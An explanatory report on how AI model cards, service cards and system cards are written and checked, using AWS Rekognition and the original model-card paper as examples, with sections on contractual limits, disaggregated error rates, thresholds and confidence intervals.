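# Model Cards and AI Service Cards: How They Are Written, How to Check Them, and Whether They Let Companies Regulate Themselves

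## What model cards and service cards are, and why companies publish them

A model card is a public document in which the developer of a machine-learning model states what the model is for, how well it works and where it fails. An AI Service Card does the same for a service that customers use over the internet without seeing the underlying model. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the model card in 2018. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, introduced the service card in November 2022. Other companies publish similar documents under names such as FactSheet, Transparency Note and system card. In this report, "card" means any of these documents.

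Model cards and service cards began as voluntary measures. The company that builds the system writes the card, chooses the tests behind it and decides what to leave out. Cards are therefore an example of self-regulation, in which companies set, apply and report on their own rules and no public authority can compel them.

### Models, services and products

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from example data instead of hand-written rules. It turns an input into an output, such as a recording into text, or two photographs of faces into a score for how alike they are. Anyone who has the model's files can run, test and change it on their own machines.

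A company that offers a hosted service keeps the model on its own machines. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM Research, defines a service as a function that a customer reaches through the cloud, usually through a programming interface. One service can contain several models. A service that turns speech in one language into speech in another, for instance, may need one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. A good score for one of these models does not show how well the whole service works, and *FactSheets* points out that safe components can add up to an unsafe system.

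Several services can also use the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single language model released in two forms. Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A reader who knew only the underlying model's abilities would not know which of them are available to Fable users.

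The customer then builds a product around the service. In its *Transparency Note Azure Cognitive Services* (2019), a guide to the Face API for face recognition, Microsoft calls the service a "building block" and declines to give a general accuracy figure. Accuracy in use depends on the cameras, lighting, people in front of the camera and staff who interpret the output, and the customer controls most of these.

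Microsoft illustrates this with two products. A bank that uses face recognition at login wants very few false matches, since each one could let a stranger into an account. It therefore sets a high threshold, the score above which it treats the service's output as a match, and sends a code to the phones of genuine customers whom the system fails to recognise. In an app that finds family photographs, missed matches matter more than false ones, because the user can quickly scroll past a few wrong faces but would be annoyed if the app missed a relative in a faded print.

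Three parties are involved. The provider builds and offers the service and writes the card. The customer is the organisation that uses the service in its own product or decisions. The affected person is someone the service produces a result about, such as the account holder at the login screen, and usually doesn't see the card.

A customer can send test inputs to a service and study the outputs, but it cannot see the training data or which groups of people the provider included in its tests unless the provider discloses them. Arnold and colleagues add that the provider's team is mostly data scientists while the customer's tends to be software developers, so the customer is also less equipped to evaluate the information it has. They fear a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and will pay only for average quality,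 which drives better sellers out. Amazon and Microsoft both recommend that customers run their own tests, which narrows the information gap. But testing requires suitable data with known correct answers, and it covers only the cases the customer thought to try.

Large technology companies depend on their own suppliers in the same way. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs, runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In its card for the product, Microsoft refers readers to OpenAI's documentation for more about OpenAI's models and to an Anthropic system card for the known limitations of Anthropic's. Microsoft also offers models through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It says it has evaluated the ones its Azure cloud business sells directly, but not the others, including Anthropic's.

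### Three kinds of card

A model card describes one trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommends a document of one or two pages with test results for each relevant group of people and each relevant condition, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. One of its two worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists suitable uses, such as finding the smiling pictures in an album, and rules out detecting emotion, because the people who labelled the training pictures had judged only how the faces looked. It also gives error rates by age and gender. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. The researchers noted that they had not measured errors by race or skin type because the test data lacked those labels, although earlier work had found large differences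 in accuracy across those groups.

An AI Service Card describes one hosted service or group of models. AWS divides it into four parts: basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design considerations such as fairness and explainability, and advice on deployment and performance. The advice takes up a good share of the card because customers cannot alter the model but can change much about how they use it, including the quality of the images or recordings they submit.

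A system card is a longer report on a general-purpose model and its safeguards, which the developer publishes at release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta used the name earlier, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022), for an overview of the parts of a machine-learning system, how they interact and what data they use. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented these overviews as a way to help everyday users understand ranking and recommendation. People still use the terms loosely and often call a system card a model card.

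### Where the formats came from

Model cards and service cards descend from the datasheets that come with electronic components. Real capacitors differ from the textbook ideal in ways that can ruin one circuit and make no difference to another, so manufacturers publish operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses for each part. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing the same for the data that developers use to train and test models. The first draft, circulated on 23 March 2018, included questions ranging from why someone created a dataset to who will maintain it.

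The comparison with electronics is weakest on testing. The International Electrotechnical Commission specifies how manufacturers should test components, and datasheets report the results so that engineers can compare them across suppliers. Mitchell and colleagues noted that machine learning had no standard stress tests or standard format for reporting them. A model card can therefore look like a datasheet without reporting results from standardized tests.

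Companies also influenced which questions the documents include. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology firms, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that were grouped in one section. The researchers removed the section and spread its questions through the rest of the document. After advice from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions that asked directly about compliance with regulations with factual questions relevant to compliance. These changes probably produced more answers, but they also mean that what companies were willing to put in writing influenced the format from the beginning.

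IBM's FactSheets followed in August 2018 and extended the idea from datasets to services. Arnold and colleagues modeled them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's written assurance that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. American rules allow this for many consumer goods but require an approved laboratory to test children's products. The IBM researchers wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, to give suppliers and customers time to agree on the contents and to protect suppliers' freedom to innovate. They expected customer demand and peer pressure to eventually make FactSheets as normal as Energy Star labels on refrigerators.

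They added the condition that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test setups, because a supplier may pick the ones that make its service look good. Precise common definitions, they wrote, would let customers repeat the tests and might make compulsory outside testing unnecessary. They also reported the opposing view, that voluntary efforts by industry are welcome but should not hinder legislation.

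"Model Cards for Model Reporting" appeared later in 2018 and was presented at a conference in January 2019. It responded to a series of failures that were discovered only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru, a co-author of both the datasheet and the model card papers, later tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The programs made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but were wrong about darker-skinned women as much as a third of the time.

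Microsoft came to the same practice through face recognition. It adopted six principles for the technology in late 2018, and its *Facial recognition* post argued that companies "should not wait for governments to act". The Face API note of March 2019 was an early result, and Microsoft later counted 33 Transparency Notes published since 2019. The company is now moving to a new format. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), it has published 20 "application cards" and "platform cards" since January 2026. Their templates reflect new legal requirements, research with partners, and customers' interest in concrete guidance. Microsoft (2026) still issues a Transparency Note for the consumer version of Copilot, dated 18 August 2026.

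### Amazon's launch and the argument over goodwill

AWS (2022) released its first three service cards on 30 November 2022. They covered Rekognition's face-matching feature; Textract AnalyzeID, which extracts information from identity documents; and the version of Transcribe that turns recordings of American English into text. Dastin and Dave (2022) reported for Reuters that Amazon had deliberately started with software that touches on sensitive demographic issues.

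The cards contained usable warnings. Amazon stated that Rekognition does not support matching faces that are too blurry for a human to recognise or mostly covered by hair or hands. In the transcription card, it cautioned that customers could produce unfair results for different demographic groups if they processed some recordings differently from others. Each card also applies to a particular release. AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* card, for example, covers the release current on 7 November 2022. But the cards did not meet the condition that IBM's researchers had set four years earlier. AWS reported results on an evaluation dataset that it described as representative of a common use, called the results an example, and urged customers to run their own tests.

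Amazon said it published the cards because customers had asked for transparency. Michael Kearns, a University of Pennsylvania professor who is also an Amazon scholar, told Reuters that the decision followed privacy and fairness audits of the company's software and came when regulation was approaching. Dastin and Dave saw the cards as an attempt to repair Amazon's image after a public dispute in 2019 over Rekognition's accuracy. Gartner analyst Svetlana Sicular told VentureBeat that Amazon was catching up with Microsoft and Google and needed transparency to stay competitive.

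All of these explanations are probably partly true. Each gives a company a reason to publish a card, but a much weaker reason to include an unflattering number in it. Cards also help divide responsibility. Microsoft describes its new ones as reinforcing "shared responsibility" between itself and its customers, and Arnold and colleagues expected FactSheets to form the basis of service contracts. If a provider has warned in writing against using blurry images, it can point to that warning when a customer uses them anyway.

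Kearns thought the most important part of the launch was "the commitment to do this on an ongoing basis and an expanded basis". He expected the cards to grow in number and in detail. Jessica Newman, director of the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that companies were publishing more of these disclosures, but said "we shouldn't be dependent upon the goodwill of companies" for basic details of systems that can have an enormous influence on people's lives.

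Newman's objection would stand even if Amazon kept every promise that Kearns described, because nothing would oblige Amazon to continue or a less careful competitor to start. Reuters reported that she called for more industry standards as a remedy. A standard can specify what a card must contain and how a provider must run the tests, which would partly meet IBM's condition, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to write a card.

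Mitchell and colleagues, who invented the model card, wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. They recommended using cards alongside third-party audits, attempts by outsiders to make the model fail, and better channels for user complaints. Their caveat applies even more to service cards, because outsiders can test only the version of a service that the provider is running that day, whereas anyone with a model's files can rerun the developer's tests on the same model years later.

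### Four tests

Goodwill and integrity are hard to observe from outside, but their results are easier to check. Four tests apply to any card, whatever its format:

1. Is it published? A customer should be able to find a card for the service it is actually using, and so should an affected person who wants to challenge a result.
2. Is it complete? The card should cover the uses, groups and conditions that matter for the service, including those where it does badly.
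3. Is it true? Someone else who repeats the tests on the current release should get much the same results.
4. Does anyone act on it? A customer who reads the card might raise a threshold, drop a planned use or choose another provider.

A card can pass one of these tests and fail another, and improving it on one can make another harder to pass. A person who had worked on such documents at two large companies told Reuters that it was hard to keep them short enough for people to read, yet detailed and current enough to reflect frequent changes in the software.

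## Deciding what a card must cover

Whether a card is complete depends on what its readers have to decide. Mitchell and colleagues had several readers in mind: an organisation choosing whether to adopt a model, a software developer designing a product around it, a policymaker who wants to know how it could fail, and a person affected by its output who wants a remedy. They proposed a nine-part template that writers could adapt to the model and its audience. AWS also names a broad audience for its service cards, but most of the content is for customers building with the service.

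### The nine parts of a model card

The model details cover who developed the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions. Customers need the version to tell whether a known fault affects the model they have. In the researchers' second worked example, a model that scores online comments for toxicity, version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated such terms more evenly. The developer's name can also point to a conflict of interest.

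The intended use section helps a customer decide whether to consider the model. It covers the main uses, the main users and the uses that are out of scope. The researchers took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys, and their sample warnings, such as "for use on black-and-white images only", are specific enough to act on. Their toxicity card rules out fully automated moderation, so a forum planning to delete comments without human review would know that the model isn't intended for that.

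Factors are things that could change how well the model works. They include groups of people, the instruments that capture the input, such as cameras, and the environment, such as lighting. The writer lists the factors that could plausibly matter and the factors that the developer tested, and explains any difference. This may be the most useful part of the template for a customer, who will have to test any relevant factors that the developer didn't. For instance, the smile detector's card lists camera type, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant but gives results only by age and gender.

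In the metrics section, the writer explains which errors the developer measured and why. Different people care about different errors. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, the operators of a surveillance system want it to miss as few people as possible, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. A single accuracy figure does not show this conflict, so the researchers recommend reporting each type of error and stating which ones the developer prioritised. They also ask for the threshold used to produce the figures and some measure of uncertainty. For digital cards, they suggest a slider that shows how the error rates change as the threshold moves.

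Customers can use the section on evaluation data to judge whether the results apply to their situation, and auditors can use it to repeat the tests if the data are public. Mitchell and colleagues want the data to include difficult cases as well as typical ones. They suggest that a model meant for a workplace with fairly similar staff be tested once on people like the staff and again on people who may be harder for it, such as children and the elderly. A separate section describes the training data, which can help readers guess where the model might fail in ways nobody tested.

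Quantitative analyses give the results for each factor and then for combinations of factors. The researchers explain the need for combinations with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, but the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. Separate error rates for women and for darker-skinned people can similarly hide a high error rate for darker-skinned women, so an organisation that has to treat its customers or applicants fairly needs the combined results.

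The ethical considerations part matters most to policymakers and affected people. The writer states whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could inform decisions about health or safety, what the developer did to reduce risks, and who could be harmed. A developer that considered a harm but could not estimate it should say so. The caveats and recommendations come last and cover whatever remains, including which groups are missing from the test data and what an ideal test set would contain, so that the next tester has a place to start.

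Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, proposed splitting ethical considerations into two categories. A new one, trustworthiness, would cover properties such as reliability, privacy and fairness, on which European, American and international guidelines largely agree. The other would keep the original questions under the name "risk environment and risk management". They also noted a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. New categories would do little about that unless someone also wrote them for readers without technical training.

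### What a service card adds and leaves out

AWS's card for Rekognition face matching, in the version for the release current on 30 October 2024, shows how the four parts of a service card work. Under basic concepts, AWS explains that the service gives a pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer then decides whether the faces belong to the same person by setting a threshold, using human judgement, or both. AWS also lists things that can make pictures of the same person look different, such as lighting, head position, sunglasses and makeup.

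The intended uses fall into two groups, much like Microsoft's examples of a bank and a photo app. AWS gives 95 as an example of a high threshold for identity verification and 80 as a lower one for finding people in films or family photographs, where pictures of the same person vary more.

In the design part, AWS explains that the service finds the face, crops and straightens the image, converts it into a list of numbers called a face vector, and compares that vector with another. Like Microsoft, AWS warns that accuracy depends on the conditions in which the service is used. For example, a customer with a blurry doorway camera will probably see different error rates from one that receives well-lit smartphone selfies.

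Most of the deployment advice concerns the customer's workflow, meaning everything that happens before and after the service produces a score. To choose a threshold, a customer should collect representative pairs of images, label each pair as a match or a non-match, and try different values until the results are acceptable. The customer should apply the same image and threshold rules to every demographic group. Searching a large collection of faces calls for extra care because a larger collection is more likely to include people who look alike. AWS also recommends retesting from time to time to catch drift, a change in results caused by changes in the customer's images or the service itself.

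| Subject | Model card template (2018) | Rekognition face-matching card (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, date, version, model type, licence, contact | Service, functions covered, release date, feedback form; no specific model type |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses out of scope | Two groups of uses with example thresholds; unsupported images; limit on police use |
| Factors | Relevant factors, tested factors, and reasons for any difference | Seven sources of variation in images; no list of the ones left untested |
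| Metrics | Error types, threshold, uncertainty | Two success rates at one threshold; no measure of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Names of datasets, reasons for choosing them, preparation | General description of one outside test set |
| Training data | As much detail as for evaluation data, or at least the mix of groups | "Large training datasets" with many kinds of variation |
| Results | Every group, and combinations of groups | Lowest rates among six groups |
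| Ethics | Sensitive data, effects on people, mitigations, possible harms | Material under fairness, privacy, transparency and governance |
| Workflow | No separate part | Image quality, choice of threshold, human review, consistency, drift |

Customers' lack of control over the model explains one of the service card's omissions, since they have less use for details of its architecture.

AWS reports the lowest success rates, on two measures, that the outside testing laboratory iBeta found among six groups defined by skin tone and gender. These are more useful than averages because no group did worse. But the reader cannot tell which group came last, or whether it was the same group on both measures. The test images were also sharp, well lit and unobstructed, so the results are a poor guide to how the system would perform with a doorway camera. A customer trying to learn whom its system might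 wrongly turn away would need results for each group and tests on poorer images.

### How much to put in one card

A writer must decide how much of a provider's technology one card should cover. AWS wrote a separate card for another Rekognition feature, which checks that a user is a real person in front of the camera and not a photograph, mask or recorded video. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, this feature needs a screen of at least four inches and may reject more genuine users in bright sunlight. Neither limit has much to do with comparing two photographs, so separate cards make sense.

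But customers often use the two features together. A bank can run the liveness check on a new customer and then compare the resulting selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Neither card gives an error rate for the whole sequence. If the first check passes 98% of genuine users and the second recognises 97% of those, only about 95% would get through both (0.98 × 0.97 = 0.951). If a provider recommends a combination of features, at least one of its cards should report how well the combination works.

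Separate cards also give the provider more text to keep correct. In the face-matching card, AWS describes its work to increase the rates at which the service sorts pairs correctly. In the equivalent sentence of the Face Liveness card, it describes steps to "decrease" the rates at which the service accepts genuine users and rejects fakes. Lowering those rates would make the service worse, so the word is presumably a mistake.

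Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, may prefer to cover several models in one card. In December 2024 AWS published a single card for Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, three of Amazon's own models. A year later it published a service card for Nova 2 Lite alone. Amazon also published a combined technical report and model card for the Nova 2 family, which includes a model that holds spoken conversations and one that generates text and images.

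A shared card avoids repetition and makes models easier to compare, but it works less well when the models do different jobs. For example, accuracy across accents matters for a model that processes speech but not for one that processes documents. Models with similar uses and limits can reasonably share a card as long as the provider reports results for each, as Mitchell and colleagues did for the two versions of the toxicity model.

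A card's length also limits what it can cover. Mitchell and colleagues recommended one or two pages, which leaves room for warnings and main results but not for everything an outsider would need to repeat the tests. AWS deals with this by publishing documents of different lengths. On Bedrock, its platform for AI models, a short page called *Nova 2 Lite* gives basic facts such as the launch date and links to the longer service card. The technical report gives more detail.

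This arrangement is sensible, but some customers will read only the shortest document. Any limit that could rule out a use should therefore appear there, even if the evidence for it is elsewhere. Consistent names would also help, since AWS files the short page as a "model card" and labels the link to the longer one "model/service card".

### What may stay confidential

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the model details need not include private information or proprietary training techniques. If the training data are confidential, they asked for at least the mix of groups in the data and anything else that could help readers anticipate bias.

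The toxicity card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" shows how much a developer can disclose without releasing a dataset. The training data were proprietary, but the card lists Wikipedia and the *New York Times* as sources of comments, states that crowdworkers labelled them, and gives the definition of "toxic" used for the labels. AWS could provide similar information about Rekognition's training data without releasing the images to competitors.

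Customers have few ways to fill such gaps themselves. AWS's service terms forbid them to extract a model's internal components or reproduce its training data. Information about generative models can be just as hard to get. According to the *Amazon Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Amazon does not disclose the sources of any product-usage data it used to train its flagship model. Some information is available outside the cards. *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, examined a public summary of that model's training data, which Amazon had updated on 27 July 2026. A card should link to any such document.

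Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for a provider to leave out what it did not test. AWS states that Face Liveness can detect both fakes held up to the camera and "digital injection attacks", which bypass the camera and feed in a video directly. It recommends a threshold of 80 or 90 for the more sophisticated injection attacks. But the outside test results in the Face Liveness card cover only fakes presented to the camera, at a threshold of 50. AWS could point out this difference in one sentence without revealing anything about how the service works, and a bank worried about deepfakes would want to know about it.

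### New topics for generative services

A tester can mark a face-matching result right or wrong because two photographs either show the same person or do not. Generated text and images usually have no single correct version. *Amazon Nova Canvas*, AWS's card for an image generator, calls a result "effective" only if it meets the evaluator's own standards of safety, fairness and other properties, and leaves customers to make that judgement in their own workflows. Two customers could therefore test the same release with the same prompts and honestly report different success rates. The writer of a card like this needs to explain who judged the outputs behind any success rate, and by what standards.

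The first AWS service cards, in 2022, covered fairness and bias, explainability, privacy and security, robustness, governance and transparency. By December 2024 AWS had added safety (preventing harmful output and misuse) and controllability (being able to monitor and steer a system's behaviour). It had also expanded robustness into "veracity and robustness", which covers producing correct outputs even when the inputs are unexpected or deliberately misleading.

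These additions are reasonable because a text generator can invent facts, ignore instructions or explain how to do something dangerous, while a face-matching service can only return a score. But a new heading is useful only if the provider writes something informative under it. The governance paragraphs in AWS's two Rekognition cards are almost identical. Both mention rigorous methods, expert assessments and routine testing, but neither gives an example of a review that changed the service. The glossary of the Face Liveness card defines safety and controllability, though the card has no section on either.

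By 2026, AWS had extended its cards well beyond the three services it started with, including to Nova Reel, which generates video, and Nova Multimodal Embeddings, which converts content into lists of numbers that software can search and compare. It also had a card for Nova Act, a service for building agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. The same basic format now has to describe systems that fail in very different ways.

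### When a limit binds the customer

Most of the limits in a service card are advice. The Rekognition card warns against blurry faces, for example, but the AI section of AWS's service terms doesn't prohibit customers from submitting them or require customers to use any particular threshold.

A limit becomes binding when the provider also puts it in the contract. AWS does this for some uses of Rekognition in section 50 of its service terms (version of 11 May 2026). In the card, AWS advises customers to include human review in high-risk workflows "where appropriate". Section 50.8 requires human review when law-enforcement agencies use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently and make the decision before the agency acts on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. AWS also suggests in the card that customers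 consider telling people about their use of face recognition, while section 50.8 requires these agencies to publish a description of their use. Separate *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* apply to Rekognition customers in general.

The limit on police use also rests on the contract. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its face recognition software for one year. Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) that the company later extended the moratorium "until further notice". The Rekognition card mentions the moratorium in one sentence and refers readers to section 50.9 of the service terms.

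The current rule is narrower than "police use" suggests. It applies only to police departments that use Rekognition's face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations, with an exception for finding or identifying missing persons. The sentence in the card leaves out the exception. Card writers can avoid this problem by stating who a limit applies to, what the exceptions are, and whether it is a recommendation or a contract term.

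It is also unclear whether a federal agency such as the FBI counts as a police department, because the terms define "Law Enforcement Agency" but not "police department". Section 50.8 sets conditions for law-enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations, so AWS may intend to allow some of them to do so. But Amazon said in its 2022 proxy statement that it had revised its terms on law enforcement in early 2020, before the moratorium, so the conditions may instead be left over from then.

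In January 2024, FedScoop reported that the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of a Rekognition project called Tyr. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department clarified whether the project involved face recognition. An Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation and that Rekognition has many features unrelated to comparing faces. In a later article on the department's AI inventory, FedScoop described face recognition at the FBI and the US Marshals Service and named Rekognition in the same passage. Biometric Update also reported in 2024 on an allegation, based on unverified documents from a legal case, that British police had used Amazon's technology on millions of mugshots. AWS denied breaching the moratorium.

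The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, published in November 2026, says an investigation by *The Guardian* found that the Israeli military uploaded the photos early in the Gaza war to use Rekognition. The military reportedly used the service to identify hostages and people suspected of terrorist activity. It told the newspaper that it does not comment on contracts or services related to operational needs.

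A military is not a police department, and it does not seem to meet AWS's definition of a law-enforcement agency, whose primary purpose must be criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. If so, neither the moratorium nor the requirement for a trained reviewer applied, even though a false match in a war could be at least as dangerous as one in a police investigation. The card's recommendation of human review would still have been relevant, but not binding.

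Even a binding limit is hard to enforce if the provider does not know what its customers are doing. Amazon said in 2022 that AWS would suspend or end customers' access to Rekognition if it determined that they were violating its terms. But in response to the investigation, an AWS spokesperson said the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. AWS may therefore have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or the customers themselves to reveal a violation. The disclosure rule in section 50.8 helps a little, but it covers only law-enforcement agencies and largely lets them decide what to disclose.

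Amazon can also lift the moratorium whenever it wants, which it could not do with a legal one. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reported on a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems.

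## Measuring and reporting how well a service performs

To produce the figures in a card, a provider runs its service on inputs whose correct answers it already knows and counts the mistakes. It has to report each group's result with its uncertainty. The provider should choose the groups and conditions to test, the metrics, and the threshold before it sees any results. A team that tries several thresholds and ways of dividing people into groups will be tempted to keep the combination that looks best, even if nobody means to mislead.

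### Choosing groups and conditions

A provider can start by testing the service on the people and conditions where it is most likely to fail or where a failure would do the most harm. Other industries were late to test this way. Mitchell and colleagues point out that crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics appeared only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials that included only men led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results to be broken down by age, race and gender.

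The tester then needs to know which group each person in the test data belongs to. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using people's own descriptions of themselves, or stating clearly that the labels record how people looked to an observer. The test data for their smile detector came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs in which annotators had judged age and gender by appearance. The card's results for "older men" therefore cover people who looked like older men to an annotator.

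Every extra factor multiplies the number of results. Splitting each of the six groups that AWS uses for Rekognition into four age bands would make 24 groups, and testing each group under three kinds of lighting would produce 72 results. Few test sets contain enough images for that many, so a provider will have to leave out some combinations and should list them.

### Error rates and precision

Many services answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether two photographs show the same person. Testers sort the answers into four groups and calculate all the usual metrics from the number in each. True positives (TP) are correct yeses, and true negatives (TN) are correct noes. False positives (FP) are incorrect yeses, and false negatives (FN) are incorrect noes.

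| Metric | Formula | Meaning in face matching |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Share of different-person pairs that the service calls a match |
| False negative rate | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Share of same-person pairs that the service fails to match |
| True match rate | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | Share of same-person pairs that the service matches |
| True non-match rate | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | Share of different-person pairs that the service keeps apart |
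| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Share of the service's matches that are correct |
| False discovery rate | FP ÷ (TP + FP) | Share of the service's matches that are wrong |
| False omission rate | FN ÷ (FN + TN) | Share of the service's non-matches that are wrong |

The true match rate is 1 minus the false negative rate, and the true non-match rate is 1 minus the false positive rate. Outside face matching, people usually call the true match rate "recall" or the "detection rate".

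The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse. An innocent person wants to know the false positive rate, the chance that the service will flag them. A reviewer who has received a flag wants to know the false discovery rate, the chance that the flag is wrong. The two rates can differ enormously when the service is looking for something rare.

Printing the formulas in the card helps prevent confusion. In the smile detector's card, even Mitchell and colleagues mistakenly describe the false discovery rate as a fraction of the model's negative predictions rather than its positive ones.

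What "fair" means also depends on the metric. Mitchell and colleagues note that equal false negative rates across groups satisfy a common definition of fairness called equality of opportunity. A stricter definition, equality of odds, also requires equal false positive rates. A provider that claims its service is fair should therefore name the metric it compared across groups.

For speech recognition, which produces a transcript rather than a yes-or-no answer, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing word error rates across groups. The word error rate is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

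### Fixing the threshold

If a service returns a score, its error rates depend on the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. An error rate reported without its threshold is therefore almost useless to a customer, who may plan to use a different threshold.

The provider should also explain why it chose that threshold. The smile detector's card uses 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 because, at that threshold, all the error types fall in the same range, between 4% and 14%. That is reasonable for a demonstration with no particular customer in mind, but a real product would usually have a reason to prefer one kind of error, as a bank and a photo app do.

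Testers should choose the threshold on one set of data and measure the error rates on another. If a tester tries 50 thresholds on the same 500 images and reports the best result, that result will partly reflect quirks of those images, and the service will probably do worse on new ones.

### What an average hides

The smile detector shows why each group needs its own result. Error rates between 4% and 14% might satisfy someone building a photo album, but Mitchell and colleagues found two separate problems in the results by age and gender. The detector had a high false discovery rate for older men, so the album would include some who weren't smiling. It also had a higher false negative rate for men as a whole, so the album would leave out more of their real smiles.

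The researchers suggested that further training on pictures of older men might help. But a high false discovery rate for a group does not necessarily mean that a model is worse at detecting that group's smiles. Suppose a detector finds 90% of smiles and wrongly labels 5% of unsmiling faces as smiling, whatever the person's age. If a group smiles in half of 1,000 pictures, the detector will correctly label 450 faces as smiling and wrongly label 25, a false discovery rate of about 5%. If a group smiles in a fifth of 1,000 pictures, it will correctly label 180 faces as smiling and wrongly label 40, a rate of about 18%.

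Both groups have identical false positive and false negative rates in this example. A provider could truthfully report that the detector treats them equally or very differently, depending on which error rates it chose. The smile card avoids this problem by reporting all four error rates. A card should also state how common the target was in each group's test data, to help readers tell whether a difference between groups came from the model or the mix of pictures.

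The paper's second example is the toxicity classifier from Perspective API, a comment-scoring service developed by Jigsaw. In real online comments, words such as "gay" often appear in abuse, so a model that had simply learned to penalise the word could do well on a test made of real comments. Mitchell and colleagues instead tested the classifier on artificial sentences, both toxic and harmless, made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates.

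The metric was pinned AUC, a variant of AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. If AUC is calculated only on comments that contain "gay", it can miss that a model ranks those comments in the right order but scores all of them too high. Pinned AUC also includes comments about other groups, so it falls if harmless comments about gay people score higher than toxic comments about someone else.

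Some users had already noticed that version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but an overall score could easily have hidden the problem. If one comment in 100 contains such a word and the model gets half of those comments wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the test's artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. AUC also does not measure performance at a particular threshold, so it is useful for comparing versions but not for planning. A forum that intends to hide every comment scoring above 0.8 cannot work out from the AUC how many harmless comments it would hide.

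### Reporting uncertainty

Dividing the results into groups leaves fewer test cases in each one, so chance affects each group's measured rate more. A provider can show how much by giving a 95% confidence interval for each rate. If many testers repeated the same test on fresh samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For the smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues calculated intervals by bootstrap resampling. In this method, the tester draws a random sample of the same size from the test results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate. After doing this many times, the tester typically reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the error rates.

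Bootstrapping fails when the service makes no errors in the test, because every resample also contains none. The interval then runs from zero to zero, as if the service were certainly perfect. The "rule of three" gives a useful upper bound instead. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a tester who sees no errors in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

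A service that makes no errors on 300 pairs of faces could still have an error rate of up to 1%, and one that makes none on 3,000 pairs could have a rate of up to 0.1%. To show that a false match rate is below one in a million for every group, a tester would need about three million comparisons without an error in each group.

Such numbers are harder to reach in face matching than they seem. One photograph each of 2,450 people gives about three million pairs of different people, but these pairs aren't independent. Each face appears in 2,449 of them, so one person with a very ordinary face could cause many of the errors. Applying the rule of three to the pairs would therefore make the tester too confident. A card should give the number of people as well as the number of pairs.

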